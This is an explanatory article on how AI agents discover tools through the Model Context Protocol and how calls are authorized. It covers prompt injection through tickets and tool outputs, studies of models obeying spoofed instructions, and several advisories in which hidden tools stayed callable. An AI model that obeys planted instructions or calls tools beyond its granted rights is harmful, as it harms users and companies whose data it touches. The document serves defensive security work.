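# Tool discovery and tool authorization in AI agents

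## How does an AI agent find a tool and get to use it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description and a set of inputs, such as one that looks up the weather, queries a database or sends a payment. Before an agent uses a tool, it has to learn that the tool exists and how to call it, which is discovery. A person or a piece of code also has to decide whether this agent, working for this user, may make this call, which is authorization. A list of tools looks a lot like a list of permissions, so it is easy to build a system that lets an agent call any tool on its list with no further check.

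Developers' vocabulary already tends to treat telling a model about a tool as permitting it to use the tool. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, describes a tool as "a piece of functionality that we tell the model it has access to". This does little harm when one developer writes both the application and its tools, since whoever put a refund function on the list presumably meant the model to use it. It matters more when other people supply the tools, which is what the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to allow. Anthropic open-sourced MCP on 25 November 2024 with the announcement *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) counted more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026.

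### Hosts, servers and registries

The host is the application that runs the language model and connects it to tools, such as a chat app or a coding assistant. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's computer or on the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that talks only to that server. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host gathers what they send into the model's context (the text the model works from) and handles the user's authorization decisions. The servers therefore have separate connections to the host, but text from all of them ends up in the same context, with no barriers between them there.

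People find servers through catalogues called registries. The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a third-party tracker, counted 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, nearly all from that registry. A listing there has a name, a software package and sometimes a description, so it can help someone find a server, but it doesn't determine who may use the server or for what. Claude users pick from a much shorter directory, which had just over 950 servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Some companies also keep their own registries. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, reported that Uber's system crawls internal files to turn the company's services into MCP tools, and that a language model writes the descriptions. Uber checks outside servers much more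 strictly than internal ones.

### From the list to the call

For example, an agent at a company help desk might act for one employee, who answers customers' first questions. An MCP server offers the agent four tools: `search_tickets`, `read_customer`, `issue_refund` and `delete_customer`. The employee types, "Has anyone else complained about late deliveries this week?"

By then the host's client has normally asked the server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. Shortened, the request and the start of the answer look like this:

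```
request:  { "method": "tools/list" }

answer:   { "tools": [
              { "name": "search_tickets",
                "description": "Find support tickets by keyword",
                "inputSchema": { "query": "string" } },
              ... ] }
```

Each entry is a tool definition, which under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification consists of a name, a description and an input schema, plus optional fields such as a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behavior. The server's provider writes the whole definition.

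The host then passes the definitions to the model along with the employee's question. The model cannot search anything itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it only produces a structured request, and other software runs the operation. Here the request would name `search_tickets` and supply the words "late delivery". At this point the host may ask the employee to approve the call. Whether it does depends on the host's design, and Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, point out that many users now accept such calls wholesale. If nothing stops it, the client sends the second message:

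```
request:  { "method": "tools/call",
            "params": { "name": "search_tickets",
                        "arguments": { "query": "late delivery" } } }

answer:   { "content": [ { "type": "text",
                           "text": "14 tickets found: ..." } ],
            "isError": false }
```

The server runs the search and returns the result, and the host adds it to the context. The model then either writes an answer for the employee or generates another tool call, in which case the process repeats.

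A `tools/call` request contains a tool's name and some arguments, but nothing that refers back to the tool list. A client that got the name `delete_customer` from an old list, from documentation or from a lucky guess can send the same request as one that got it from the current list. Any permission check therefore has to happen when the call is made. The host can refuse to send the call, the server can refuse to run it, or a gateway, a program that sits between them and filters traffic, can block it. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made checking at the gateway easier by putting the tool's name in a header of the web request, where the gateway can read it without opening the message.

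### Why the model cannot be the guard

Trusting the model to obey a rule such as "this employee may not issue refunds" is convenient but risky, partly because of how tool definitions reach the model. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's programming interface combines tool definitions and the developer's own instructions into a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. OpenAI likewise inserts functions into the system message, and bills developers for the text. Text written by a server's provider therefore appears alongside the application's own rules. Providers are also getting more ways to instruct the model. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a Claude feature that lets servers supply "skills", ready-made instructions for the model, alongside their tools, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and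 more with Claude* (2026).

A model cannot reliably treat some of the text it reads as instructions and the rest as information. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting instructions into material the model will read, and the model acts on them. The attacker doesn't need access to the system itself, only to something that passes through it, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can fix the cause of SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database engine separately. A language model takes in everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so he thinks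 prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Developers try to make models rank text by its source. They label each passage and train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's text, and the user's text over anything a tool returns. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models' internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify each passage's label from that activity. When they gave the models text written in a user's style but labeled as tool output, the probes mostly classified it as user text. The degree of confusion also predicted behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

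Later models still have this problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same malicious instructions in two ways, once from the user and once inside a tool's result, disguised as a user's message. Claude Opus 5 followed 28.6% of the instructions from the user and 29.7% of those from the tool. The other five models followed the tool's instructions 63% to 96% as often as the user's. These rates may differ for tools that filter text, because the researchers let the attacker insert anything, and for the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

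In these experiments, the planted text was in tool outputs. Tool definitions arrive through the system prompt, which ranks even higher, so there is no obvious reason to expect models to be more guarded about them. Training can usefully lower the odds that a model obeys a stray instruction, but a well-worded attack can still succeed, so training alone is a poor way to control access to a delete function. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs.

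### Who is calling, and with whose rights?

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may make the call. When the help-desk employee signs in, the host typically receives a string called an access token. The host attaches the token to later requests as proof that the employee let it act, which gives ordinary code something to check. The token can carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "read tickets" or "change customer records".

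PostHog, which makes analytics software, reports in its *MCP leaderboard* that 83.9% of sign-ins to its MCP server used OAuth, the usual standard for giving an application a limited token. The other 16.1% used a personal API key, a secret string that the user copies into the host's settings. In larger organizations, employees may not have to do anything. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which an administrator authorizes a server once and staff inherit access through the groups they already belong to.

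A valid token only partly settles whether an agent may take a particular action, because scopes tend to be coarse. One scope for changing customer records might cover both correcting a phone number and deleting the whole account. Membership in the "support" group shows that someone works in support, but not that they may delete a particular customer's account today.

Some programs never present a specific permission and instead act with whatever rights their process has, which security engineers call ambient authority. Local MCP servers, for example, run code directly on the user's machine, as Beretta and colleagues note, and can open any file the user can unless their access is restricted. The help desk could have the same problem without running anything locally. Suppose its server logs in to the customer database with a single administrator account. The database then accepts every deletion,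 because that account may delete customers and the request no longer shows that it came from a junior employee's agent. Only the server can still check whether that employee is allowed to delete customers.

The Model Context Protocol specification describes a handle, on servers that require sign-in, as "a name, not a capability". A handle is an identifier that a tool returns for later use, such as the number of a shopping basket, and a capability is something that gives whoever holds it the right to act. Even if a caller knows the basket's number, the server should check on every call whether that caller may access the basket. The same reasoning applies to tool names, so knowing a tool's name should not by itself give an agent the right to use it.

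### Two sets and a rule

Write *p* for the caller, here the agent acting for this particular employee. Let D(*p*) be the set of tools whose definitions reach *p*. Let A(*p*) be the set of calls that *p* may make, where a call is a tool together with its arguments. Discovery fills D(*p*), and the company's policy fills A(*p*). Each of the four help-desk tools falls into a different combination:

| | Permitted: at least some calls are in A(*p*) | Forbidden: no calls are in A(*p*) |
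|---|---|---|
| **Shown: in D(*p*)** | `search_tickets` | `issue_refund` |
| **Hidden: not in D(*p*)** | `read_customer` | `delete_customer` |

The server sends everyone in support the same list of tools. It includes the ticket search tool, which the employee needs for work and is allowed to use. It also includes the refund tool, although only supervisors may issue refunds. Listing a tool that can't be used may be deliberate. OpenAI, for example, lets developers keep the full list in the prompt while restricting the model to some of the tools on it, because an unchanged list costs less to process again.

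The employee may also read the records of customers whose tickets they handle, but `read_customer` is missing from the initial list because long lists cost money and make the model's choices less accurate. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 functions and letting the model search for the rest. `delete_customer` is also missing from the list, but it is forbidden. The agent can't tell this difference from the list, since both tools are absent.

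Under the separation rule, **a call *c* requested by *p* runs only if *c* ∈ A(*p*), whatever tools D(*p*) contains.** Other things, such as the employee clicking "no", can still stop a permitted call.

Matching the tool list to the caller's permissions doesn't remove the need to check permission on each call. MCP lets a server tailor its list to the scopes on the caller's token, which saves the agent from trying some tools it can't use. But the list can never match the permissions exactly, because it has one entry per tool, while permission often depends on the arguments. For example, an employee's agent may be allowed to use `read_customer` to look up the customer who wrote in this morning, but not the employee's ex-husband. The list can also be out of date, because clients may store it for a period that the server sets, five minutes in the specification's example, and an employee can lose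 a permission in less time than that.

The rule works only as well as the policy behind A(*p*), and it doesn't block a call that the employee is entitled to make but never wanted. For example, if an attacker plants text in a ticket that gets the agent to open the record of a customer the employee serves, the rule allows the call. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its own.

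## Does the Model Context Protocol treat a listed tool as a permitted one?

The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 does not treat a listed tool as a permitted one. It has separate rules for listing tools and for controlling access to them, and a server may list a tool that the caller isn't allowed to use. But the access rules are short and several are only recommendations, so a developer can follow the specification and still build an agent that runs any listed tool.

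### Requirements and recommendations

The Model Context Protocol specification doesn't formally require hosts to get a user's consent before running a listed tool. Its overview states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool," but the "must" is in lower case. As in many internet standards, such words have a fixed meaning only in capitals: MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. A capitalized MUST in that sentence would bar hosts from running a tool merely because a server had listed it. The capitalized rule on the same subject is that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a call.

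These are the main rules that bear on listing and permission:

| Rule | Applies to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Implement "proper access controls" | Servers | Required |
| Don't vary the tool list by connection | Servers | Required |
| Distrust tool annotations, unless they come from a trusted server | Clients | Required |
| Let a person refuse calls | Hosts | Recommended |
| Show the user a call's inputs before sending it | Clients | Recommended |
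| Tailor the tool list to the caller's authorization | Servers | Optional |
| Support MCP's authorization system | Clients and servers | Optional |

The rule about access controls is the most important of these and also the vaguest. It is a single line in the Model Context Protocol specification, listed with rules about validating inputs and limiting how often clients can call a tool, and it doesn't specify what a server should check or when. One help-desk server might check whether an employee may delete a particular customer, while another checks only that the employee has signed in, and both providers could say that they comply. Compliance is also harder to test than whether a tool list contains the right fields, because a test program must know who should have access before it can confirm that access controls are "proper".

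Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because people designing a protocol for everything from calendars to payment systems can't know who may issue refunds at a given company. The maintainers acknowledge in the overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and they recommend that developers build consent and authorization into their applications.

### Where authorization applies

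MCP has a detailed authorization system based on access tokens. Where the system is used, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires a client to attach its token to every web request, including every tool call. The server must check that the token is meant for it and reject any that isn't. But supporting the system is optional, so a developer can put a server on the internet with no sign-in and still comply with this part of the specification.

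The token system also doesn't cover most local servers. A host usually starts a local server as a program on the user's computer and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output (stdio). The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that stdio servers not use the token system and instead take their credentials from their environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts.

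This is reasonable for a program that one person runs on their own laptop, since there is no web request to attach a token to. But the credentials then belong to the whole process, which is the ambient authority described earlier. The server also has no token it can use to distinguish between callers.

On the web, MCP's authorization works at the transport level, so the token travels with the web request, outside the MCP message. The token's scopes can limit what a caller may do, and a server can reject a call and name the missing scope. But MCP doesn't define which scopes a tool should need. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026), developers had no guidance on this in February 2026 and had to work it out themselves.

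### What the list depends on

The Model Context Protocol specification requires a server to answer a `tools/list` request with "the set of tools currently available to the requesting client". "Available" could mean that the tools exist or that this caller may use them, and the specification allows both kinds of list. A server may tailor the list to the caller's scopes, or it may return the same tools to everyone and refuse some of the calls.

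Until July, a list could also depend on the connection. A client and a server could share a session, and the server could change its list during it. For example, a database server could start by listing only `connect_database`, then add `query` and `list_tables` once the agent had connected. In that design, a tool's appearance on the list served as a kind of signal that the agent could use it.

In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) proposed removing sessions, partly because hosts had never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open from launch until the user quit. A server's tool list might also differ in a new session, so if an agent handed work to 20 subagents, each of them had to fetch every server's list again. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not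 use session identifiers in their own code, and only 2.5% used them to track application state.

The July release adopted the proposal, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* puts it first among the major changes. The database server now has to list `query` from the start. To use it, the agent must supply a connection identifier from `connect_database`, and a call without a valid identifier fails. The agent can therefore see the tool before it can use it, and the server checks the identifier when the call arrives.

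Removing sessions also affects permission. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, each request now stands alone, and any copy of a server can handle it. The machine that receives a call to `issue_refund` may not have handled the earlier request for the tool list, and the call itself contains only the tool's name and arguments. If the provider had hidden `issue_refund` from junior staff by leaving it off their lists, this machine could apply the same restriction only by working out from the token whether the caller may issue refunds, which is already a permission check. The specification includes an error for unknown tools, but no explicit rule that a server must refuse a tool it left off the caller's list. That refusal falls under "proper access controls", and a developer may not think to include it.

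### Cached lists

Clients can save time by storing and reusing a tool list. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to include two fields that guide this reuse. The `ttlMs` field gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh. The `cacheScope` field is `private` if clients may reuse the list only under the same authorization, such as the same access token, and `public` if anyone may receive the stored copy.

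A tool list marked public can reach other users even when the server requires sign-in. For example, a supervisor's agent might fetch the help desk's tools, including `issue_refund`, from a server that marks its list public. The company's gateway may then store the list and give it to a junior employee's agent. D(*p*) is now the same for both employees, although A(*p*) is not. This is fine if the provider meant to show everyone the same tools. If the provider had tailored the list to supervisors and marked it public by mistake, the junior employee's agent learns about a tool it was never supposed to see.

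In either case, the call should fail. Servers MUST apply access controls to each tool, and MUST NOT rely on `cacheScope` alone to prevent unauthorized use. The Model Context Protocol guide for Python developers summarizes this by calling `cacheScope` "a label, not a lock". The rule about `cacheScope` concerns only that caching label, so it doesn't address a server that hides tools by filtering its list. The access control requirement still applies to that server, and it is the specification's clearest separation of seeing a tool from being allowed to use it.

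*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed both fields and made `cacheScope` compulsory because no default would be safe for older servers. However, a code comment in the same proposal gives `public`, the riskier choice, as the default. The official development kits have more cautious defaults. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a Python server's lists are private and go stale immediately by default.

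A stored tool list can be out of date for much longer than the five minutes in the specification's example. The Model Context Protocol client for TypeScript accepts a lifetime of up to 24 hours, so an agent could keep seeing `issue_refund` for most of a day after its user lost the right to issue refunds. A server can announce a change sooner, but only some clients will be listening for announcements. McCaffrey considers the security risk of long lifetimes minimal, since clients can ignore them and fetch a new list. That seems right for any server that checks each call, because the worst result is a refused request. However, if a host or gateway uses the stored list to decide which calls to let through, it will apply outdated permissions until the list is refreshed.

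### When a name works as a key

Servers that used to keep a shopping basket in a session now return a handle for it. The specification's remark that a handle is "a name, not a capability" fits the separation rule well, but it appears in a non-normative passage, so nobody has to follow it. MCP also has no formal concept of a handle. Its messages carry a basket number as ordinary text, so there is nothing for the protocol to enforce.

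The advice matters in practice because Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and instructions to subagents, where people other than the basket's owner may see them. Google Docs has the same problem. Anyone who sees a document's web address can copy its identifier, so a separate access list determines who can open the document. MCP's old session identifiers also needed this kind of check. The Python kit's session manager matched requests to sessions by identifier alone, so any signed-in user who obtained someone else's identifier could take over that person's session.

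The remark applies only to servers that authenticate their callers. Without sign-in, a server can check only the handle, so anyone who holds it can use the basket, which makes the handle a capability. Alexander recommends that these servers generate long random handles that expire, as websites do for password-reset links. Such handles are reasonably safe if nobody leaks them.

Tool names can't be protected by making them random, as basket numbers can, because a tool needs a name and description that the model can understand. A name like `delete_customer` is easy to guess, so leaving that tool off the list provides very little protection on a server with no sign-in.

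### Hints about what a tool does

A tool definition can include annotations, and hosts may use them to decide whether to ask the user before a call. MCP has had four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behavior since March 2025:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | True |
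| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True |

If a provider leaves out all four hints, the host should assume that the tool may delete data, that repeating a call may do further damage, and that the tool reaches outside systems. A provider who wants fewer warnings has to claim that the tool is safer than these defaults imply.

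The host often cannot verify the claim. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers say this problem came up when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag known to be "not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

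Hosmer's rule may be too broad, because some false hints do more harm than others. Falsely labeling a tool destructive gives the user an unnecessary warning, but falsely labeling it read-only may lead the host to skip the confirmation that would have stopped a deletion. A host can therefore accept hints that make it more careful from almost any server, but it needs a reason to trust the server before accepting hints that make it less careful.

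As a compromise, the maintainers called all annotations hints, required clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. They also suggest asking of any new annotation, "Is it a hint or a contract?" A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation helps only when it is true, the maintainers think it belongs in something that can enforce it, such as the authorization system or a sandbox that restricts what the program can do.

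By this test, `readOnlyHint` is a borderline case. The maintainers' example of its use is skipping the confirmation dialog, which is safe only if the tool is read-only. They say hosts should do this only for trusted servers. The host must then decide which servers to trust, and according to the post, most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no further distinctions.

In March there were five proposals to add to the four hints, including one written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI for labeling trust and sensitivity, and others for flagging secrets and unsafe output. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of April set up a group to consider the subject, with four draft proposals on its first agenda. The group can only make recommendations, and a draft still has to go through review before the protocol's core maintainers decide on it.

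Progress since then has been slow. The August roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists five priority areas, and tool annotations aren't among them. On 28 November, the protocol's official list of accepted and final proposals contained no new annotations. Adding some would give hosts more information about each tool, but a dishonest provider could fill in the new fields falsely too.

### How a list turns into permission

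The specification doesn't treat a listed tool as a permitted one. It lets servers list tools that the caller can't use, and it requires access controls regardless of what the list contains. Still, it describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. The model can therefore use any tool on the list unless the host, the server or a gateway intervenes.

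Suppose a support worker installs the help desk server locally, and the server reads an administrator's password from its settings, as the specification suggests for stdio. The server lists all four tools and falsely marks `delete_customer` as read-only. The host trusts the server because the worker installed it, so it skips the confirmation. The model can then delete any customer in the database without any check stopping it.

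It is hard to say which rule has been broken. The host has not followed a recommendation about human approval, which it is allowed to do. It has also relied on an annotation from a server that it had decided to trust. The server's provider has lied in the annotation and arguably failed to implement proper access controls. But the provider could reply that only someone with access to the worker's computer can start the server, and the specification has no definition of "proper" to settle the dispute.

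Defenders of the design can compare MCP to HTTP, the web's basic protocol, which doesn't specify who may open which page either. When an administrator's page is open to everyone, people blame the website. MCP servers are in a similar position. A company that already has good access rules can also apply them to tool calls without waiting for the protocol to define any.

The comparison is fair to servers but understates the host's role. A person browsing the web usually chooses which link to click, whereas in MCP a model chooses from the list after reading text from the servers and from anyone whose emails or tickets pass through them. The host may then run the chosen tool within seconds, and many of the people who could object aren't watching. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while companies want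 more detailed annotations than MCP now has.

The August roadmap addresses part of this problem. MCP's authorization system is designed for a person to approve access in a browser, but more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud while their users are away. The maintainers want a standard way for servers to recognize these agents and for an agent to pass narrower rights to its subagents. A server could then distinguish an employee's agent from a subagent that should only search tickets, but the server's developer would still have to write the rule that stops the subagent from issuing refunds.

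## What goes wrong when hiding a tool is the only barrier?

If a server hides a tool but doesn't check permission when a call arrives, anyone who knows the tool's name can still use it. The MCP server mcp-server-kubernetes, which lets agents manage a Kubernetes cluster (the group of machines on which a company runs its software), had this flaw before version 3.6.0. An operator could set the server to read-only, which removed the deletion tool from its tool list, but the server still ran the tool for any client that called it. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-46519.

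### The read-only server that could delete

The Kubernetes server had three settings for restricting agents. `ALLOW_ONLY_READONLY_TOOLS` kept only tools that read information, `ALLOW_ONLY_NON_DESTRUCTIVE_TOOLS` removed tools that could destroy something, and `ALLOWED_TOOLS` kept only tools the operator named. The documentation described all three as access controls, according to the security advisory reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026). The server applied the settings when it answered a `tools/list` request, but when it received a `tools/call` request, it looked up the tool by name and ran it without checking them.

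Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security discovered the problem. The advisory described the access control as "effectively cosmetic". In tests on a live cluster, each of the three settings removed `kubectl_delete` from the list, but the server still ran the tool when a client called it directly. Clients could also run commands inside software running on the cluster and manage the cluster's machines.

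The server also had a login token, but the token only controlled who could connect. If an operator had restricted a client to `kubectl_get`, which looks things up, the client could still sign in and call `kubectl_delete`.

The damage a caller could do depended on the permissions of the service account, which the server uses to access the cluster. If that account had read-only access, Kubernetes would refuse the deletion. But some operators give the server administrator rights over the whole cluster, which is common on development and test systems. Anyone who could reach such a server could take over the cluster, which is another example of the ambient authority problem.

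MITRE's *mcp-server-kubernetes Affected By Tool Access Control Bypass* (2026) lists GitHub's severity rating for the flaw as 8.8 out of 10. The rating reflects that an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network with only low-level privileges and without any action by another user. In an assessment included in the same record and dated the day of publication in June, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted that a public demonstration of the flaw existed. That is one level below known attacks on CISA's scale.

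### The flaw in terms of sets

To explain this failure, let R(*p*) be the set of calls that the server will actually run for *p*. The separation rule then requires every call in R(*p*) to be in A(*p*).

Suppose the operator has set `ALLOWED_TOOLS` to `kubectl_get`:

| | Before version 3.6.0 | From version 3.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **D(*p*), the tools shown** | `kubectl_get` | `kubectl_get` |
| **A(*p*), the calls permitted** | Calls to `kubectl_get` | Calls to `kubectl_get` |
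| **R(*p*), the calls the server runs** | Calls to any tool | Calls to `kubectl_get` |

The fix applied the list's filter at the start of each tool call as well, and returned an error for any tool the filter excluded. This changed R(*p*) but not D(*p*), so an operator who tested the settings by looking at the list would have seen the right tools both before and after the fix. Exposing the flaw required calling a tool that wasn't on the list, which an agent normally doesn't do.

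This mistake is understandable. When one person runs a server on a laptop for their own agent, a shorter tool list may be all they want, because it keeps the agent from picking a destructive tool by accident. But the Kubernetes project also supported and documented shared servers that several clients reach over the web, and according to the advisory, operators relied on the settings to give different users different rights. On a shared server, some clients may be dishonest or misconfigured, and the filter is the only thing protecting the cluster from them.

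The repaired settings are still fairly coarse. They work by tool name, so a client restricted to `kubectl_get` can request any resource, limited only by the service account's permissions. They also apply to the whole server, so an operator who wants different limits for junior and senior staff would need to run two copies of the server or put a gateway in front of it.

### Four related flaws

Four other projects disclosed related flaws between April and June 2026. In each case, an operator had tried to restrict tools or could reasonably have expected a restriction, but the software still allowed some calls.

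| Software and advisory | What the operator intended | Where the check sat | What stayed reachable | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-memory-service, CVE-2026-49291 | Some clients may read memories but not change them | At the entrance to the MCP interface, where every request needed only read permission | Tools that write and delete memories | 10.65.3 checks the permission that each tool needs |
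| DeepTutor, CVE-2026-58168 | Ordinary users get only the tools that an administrator grants them | In a function that set no limit if the grant didn't mention MCP tools | Every configured MCP tool, including file, shell and browser tools | 1.4.10 denies MCP tools by default |
| Obot, GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp | Only certain groups may use a server | In the interface's list of servers and in the sign-in process | The whole server, for any signed-in user with its ID | 0.21.1 closes the gap |
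| OpenClaw, GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4 | The agent gets only the tools that a policy allows | Before the program added its bundled tools | Bundled tools that the policy should have blocked | 2026.4.20 applies the policy to bundled tools too |

The closest case to the Kubernetes one is Obot, a platform that sits between a company's users and its MCP servers. An administrator might connect a personnel system and open it to two people in human resources, and Obot's interface would correctly hide it from everyone else. But any other employee who was signed in and had the server's ID could connect through the gateway, list the tools and call them. According to Corgea's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id} that allows any authenticated user*, Obot checked permissions correctly during sign-in, but a second check, which belonged to the web interface, wrongly granted access. The sign-in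 check didn't prevent this because a request did not have to pass both checks.

Obot then forwarded these calls with its own stored credentials, so the personnel system received requests that looked legitimate. That makes Obot a confused deputy, since it used its authority for an employee who had none. The advisory says such servers may offer tools for updating employee records and submitting time-off requests, for example. Knowing the ID was enough for the employee to gain access, although Obot's designers had meant it only as a name.

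The flaw in the memory service was a missing permission check and didn't involve hiding tools. The service stores information that AI applications can look up later. It refused to let a client with a `read`-scoped token add a memory through its ordinary web interface, but the same client could add one by calling `store_memory` through MCP. According to the advisory in Corgea's *mcp-memory-service*, the MCP code passed the tool's name and arguments to the function that ran it, but not the caller's identity, so that function couldn't check the caller's permission.

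Removing `store_memory` and `delete_memory` from read-only clients' lists would not have fixed this flaw, since the service would still have run them for anyone who knew their names. A client needed a memory's identifier to delete it, but could add new memories freely. False memories could mislead any agent that later looked them up. The fix was a scope check for each tool, which runs before the call reaches the stored data, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49291*.

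DeepTutor, a tutoring application from a University of Hong Kong lab, had a flaw in how it worked out its access policy. It can host several users, and an administrator decides through "grants" what each may use. If a grant had no entry for MCP tools, the function that looked up the permitted tools returned `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". According to NVD's *CVE-2026-58168 Detail* (2026), users could then call every MCP tool that the administrator had set up. An empty list of permitted tools would have blocked all of them.

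Code can just as naturally treat a blank entry as permission or as denial, but treating it as permission is less safe. An administrator who gave a student access to some models and documents, and never thought about MCP, had in effect also given the student a way to run commands on the server. Even if the student meant no harm, text planted in something the student's agent read could have led the agent to use the same tools. The release list for HKUDS's *DeepTutor* describes the new behavior from 21 June as "deny-by-default MCP tools for non-admin users".

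OpenClaw, an open agent gateway, let operators restrict an agent's tools in several ways, such as with a list of allowed tools or a rule that only the owner may use certain ones. But it applied these rules to its core tools before adding bundled tools from MCP servers and from language servers (programs that analyze code for editors), so the agent could receive bundled tools that the operator's rules should have removed. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) classes this as a local problem of medium severity, since an outsider couldn't use it to break in over the internet.

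Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37328 · Npm · Openclaw* quotes the OpenClaw fix, which was to apply the policy to the bundled tools before adding them to the rest. This is still filtering, but filtering can be a real barrier inside a host if the host looks up every call in the same filtered set that it showed the model. A call to a tool missing from that set fails, so R(*p*) can't include a tool that D(*p*) leaves out. The Kubernetes server didn't check calls this way, because separate code handled its list and its calls.

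The protection still depends on every call going through the filter. OpenClaw's next such problem was a "loopback" feature, which let callers other than the owner skip both the owner-only rules and the checks that normally run before a call. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.24* lists it as a separate flaw, which the developers fixed in version 2026.4.24. Open WebUI, a chat application, had a similar gap in its API. According to Corgea's *Open WebUI's chat completion API allows tool restrictions to be bypassed*, the fixed version checks whether the user has a grant for an MCP server and skips the server if not.

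The severity ratings mostly reflect what the tools could reach and are a poor measure of how bad the programming error was. OpenClaw's flaw is rated 5.2 in GitLab's database, while Obot's is rated 9.6 in GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026), partly because it gave access to other companies' services that Obot had credentials for. The memory service's flaw is rated 8.1 in OSV's *CVE-2026-49291* (2026). A single flaw can also have two ratings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58168* (2026) lists DeepTutor's flaw as 8.8 on the older version of the scale and 7.7 on the newer one.

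### Why filter the list anyway?

Filtering is worth doing even on a server that checks calls, partly because tool definitions reveal information. An employee who sees a tool called `updateEmployee` learns that the company has connected its personnel system to AI agents, and the input schema shows which fields the tool can change. That information may help someone plan an attack, or the employee may have no need to know it. The official record of the DeepTutor flaw lists the ability to enumerate the tools as part of the problem, along with the ability to run them.

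A shorter list also helps the model. At the help desk, an agent that sees `issue_refund` may tell a customer that a refund is on its way, then call the tool and get an error. The refund is blocked, but the customer has been misled and the employee has to apologize. The model also has fewer wrong tools to pick from, and misleading text in a tool's definition can't affect a model that never receives it.

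Filtering reduces accidents even on a server with no permission check. With the old Kubernetes server set to read-only, a well-behaved agent would rarely have tried to delete anything, because it didn't see a tool for deleting. That might be enough for someone experimenting alone on a test cluster.

Besides causing the caching problems described earlier, hiding a tool can make an agent less helpful. If the help-desk agent is shown `issue_refund` and told that only supervisors may use it, it can tell the employee to ask a supervisor. If the tool is missing, the agent may say that refunds aren't possible. A company could reasonably show `issue_refund` and hide `delete_customer`, as long as the server refuses unauthorized calls to either.

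Filtering alone, though, offers almost no protection against a deliberate attacker. As the security company NeuralTrust points out, the Kubernetes server's tool names were in its public README, so a client could learn them without requesting a list. Such files may also be in models' training data. Keeping the names private would help only a little, since most are easy to guess.

A filter can also give operators false confidence. Without one, a junior employee's agent would eventually call `issue_refund`, and someone would notice that the call had worked. With the tool hidden, the missing authorization check may go unnoticed for years. This is a reason to test whether the server rejects unauthorized calls, separately from testing which tools it lists, but it isn't a good argument for leaving the tool visible.

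### How common are missing checks?

These advisories show that the mistake recurs in independent projects, but not how often. A flaw gets an advisory only if someone looks for it, reports it and persuades the developers to publish it. Popular open-source projects get more of this attention than a company's internal server, which the company may fix without telling anyone. A rise in advisories could mean that servers are getting worse or that more people are checking them.

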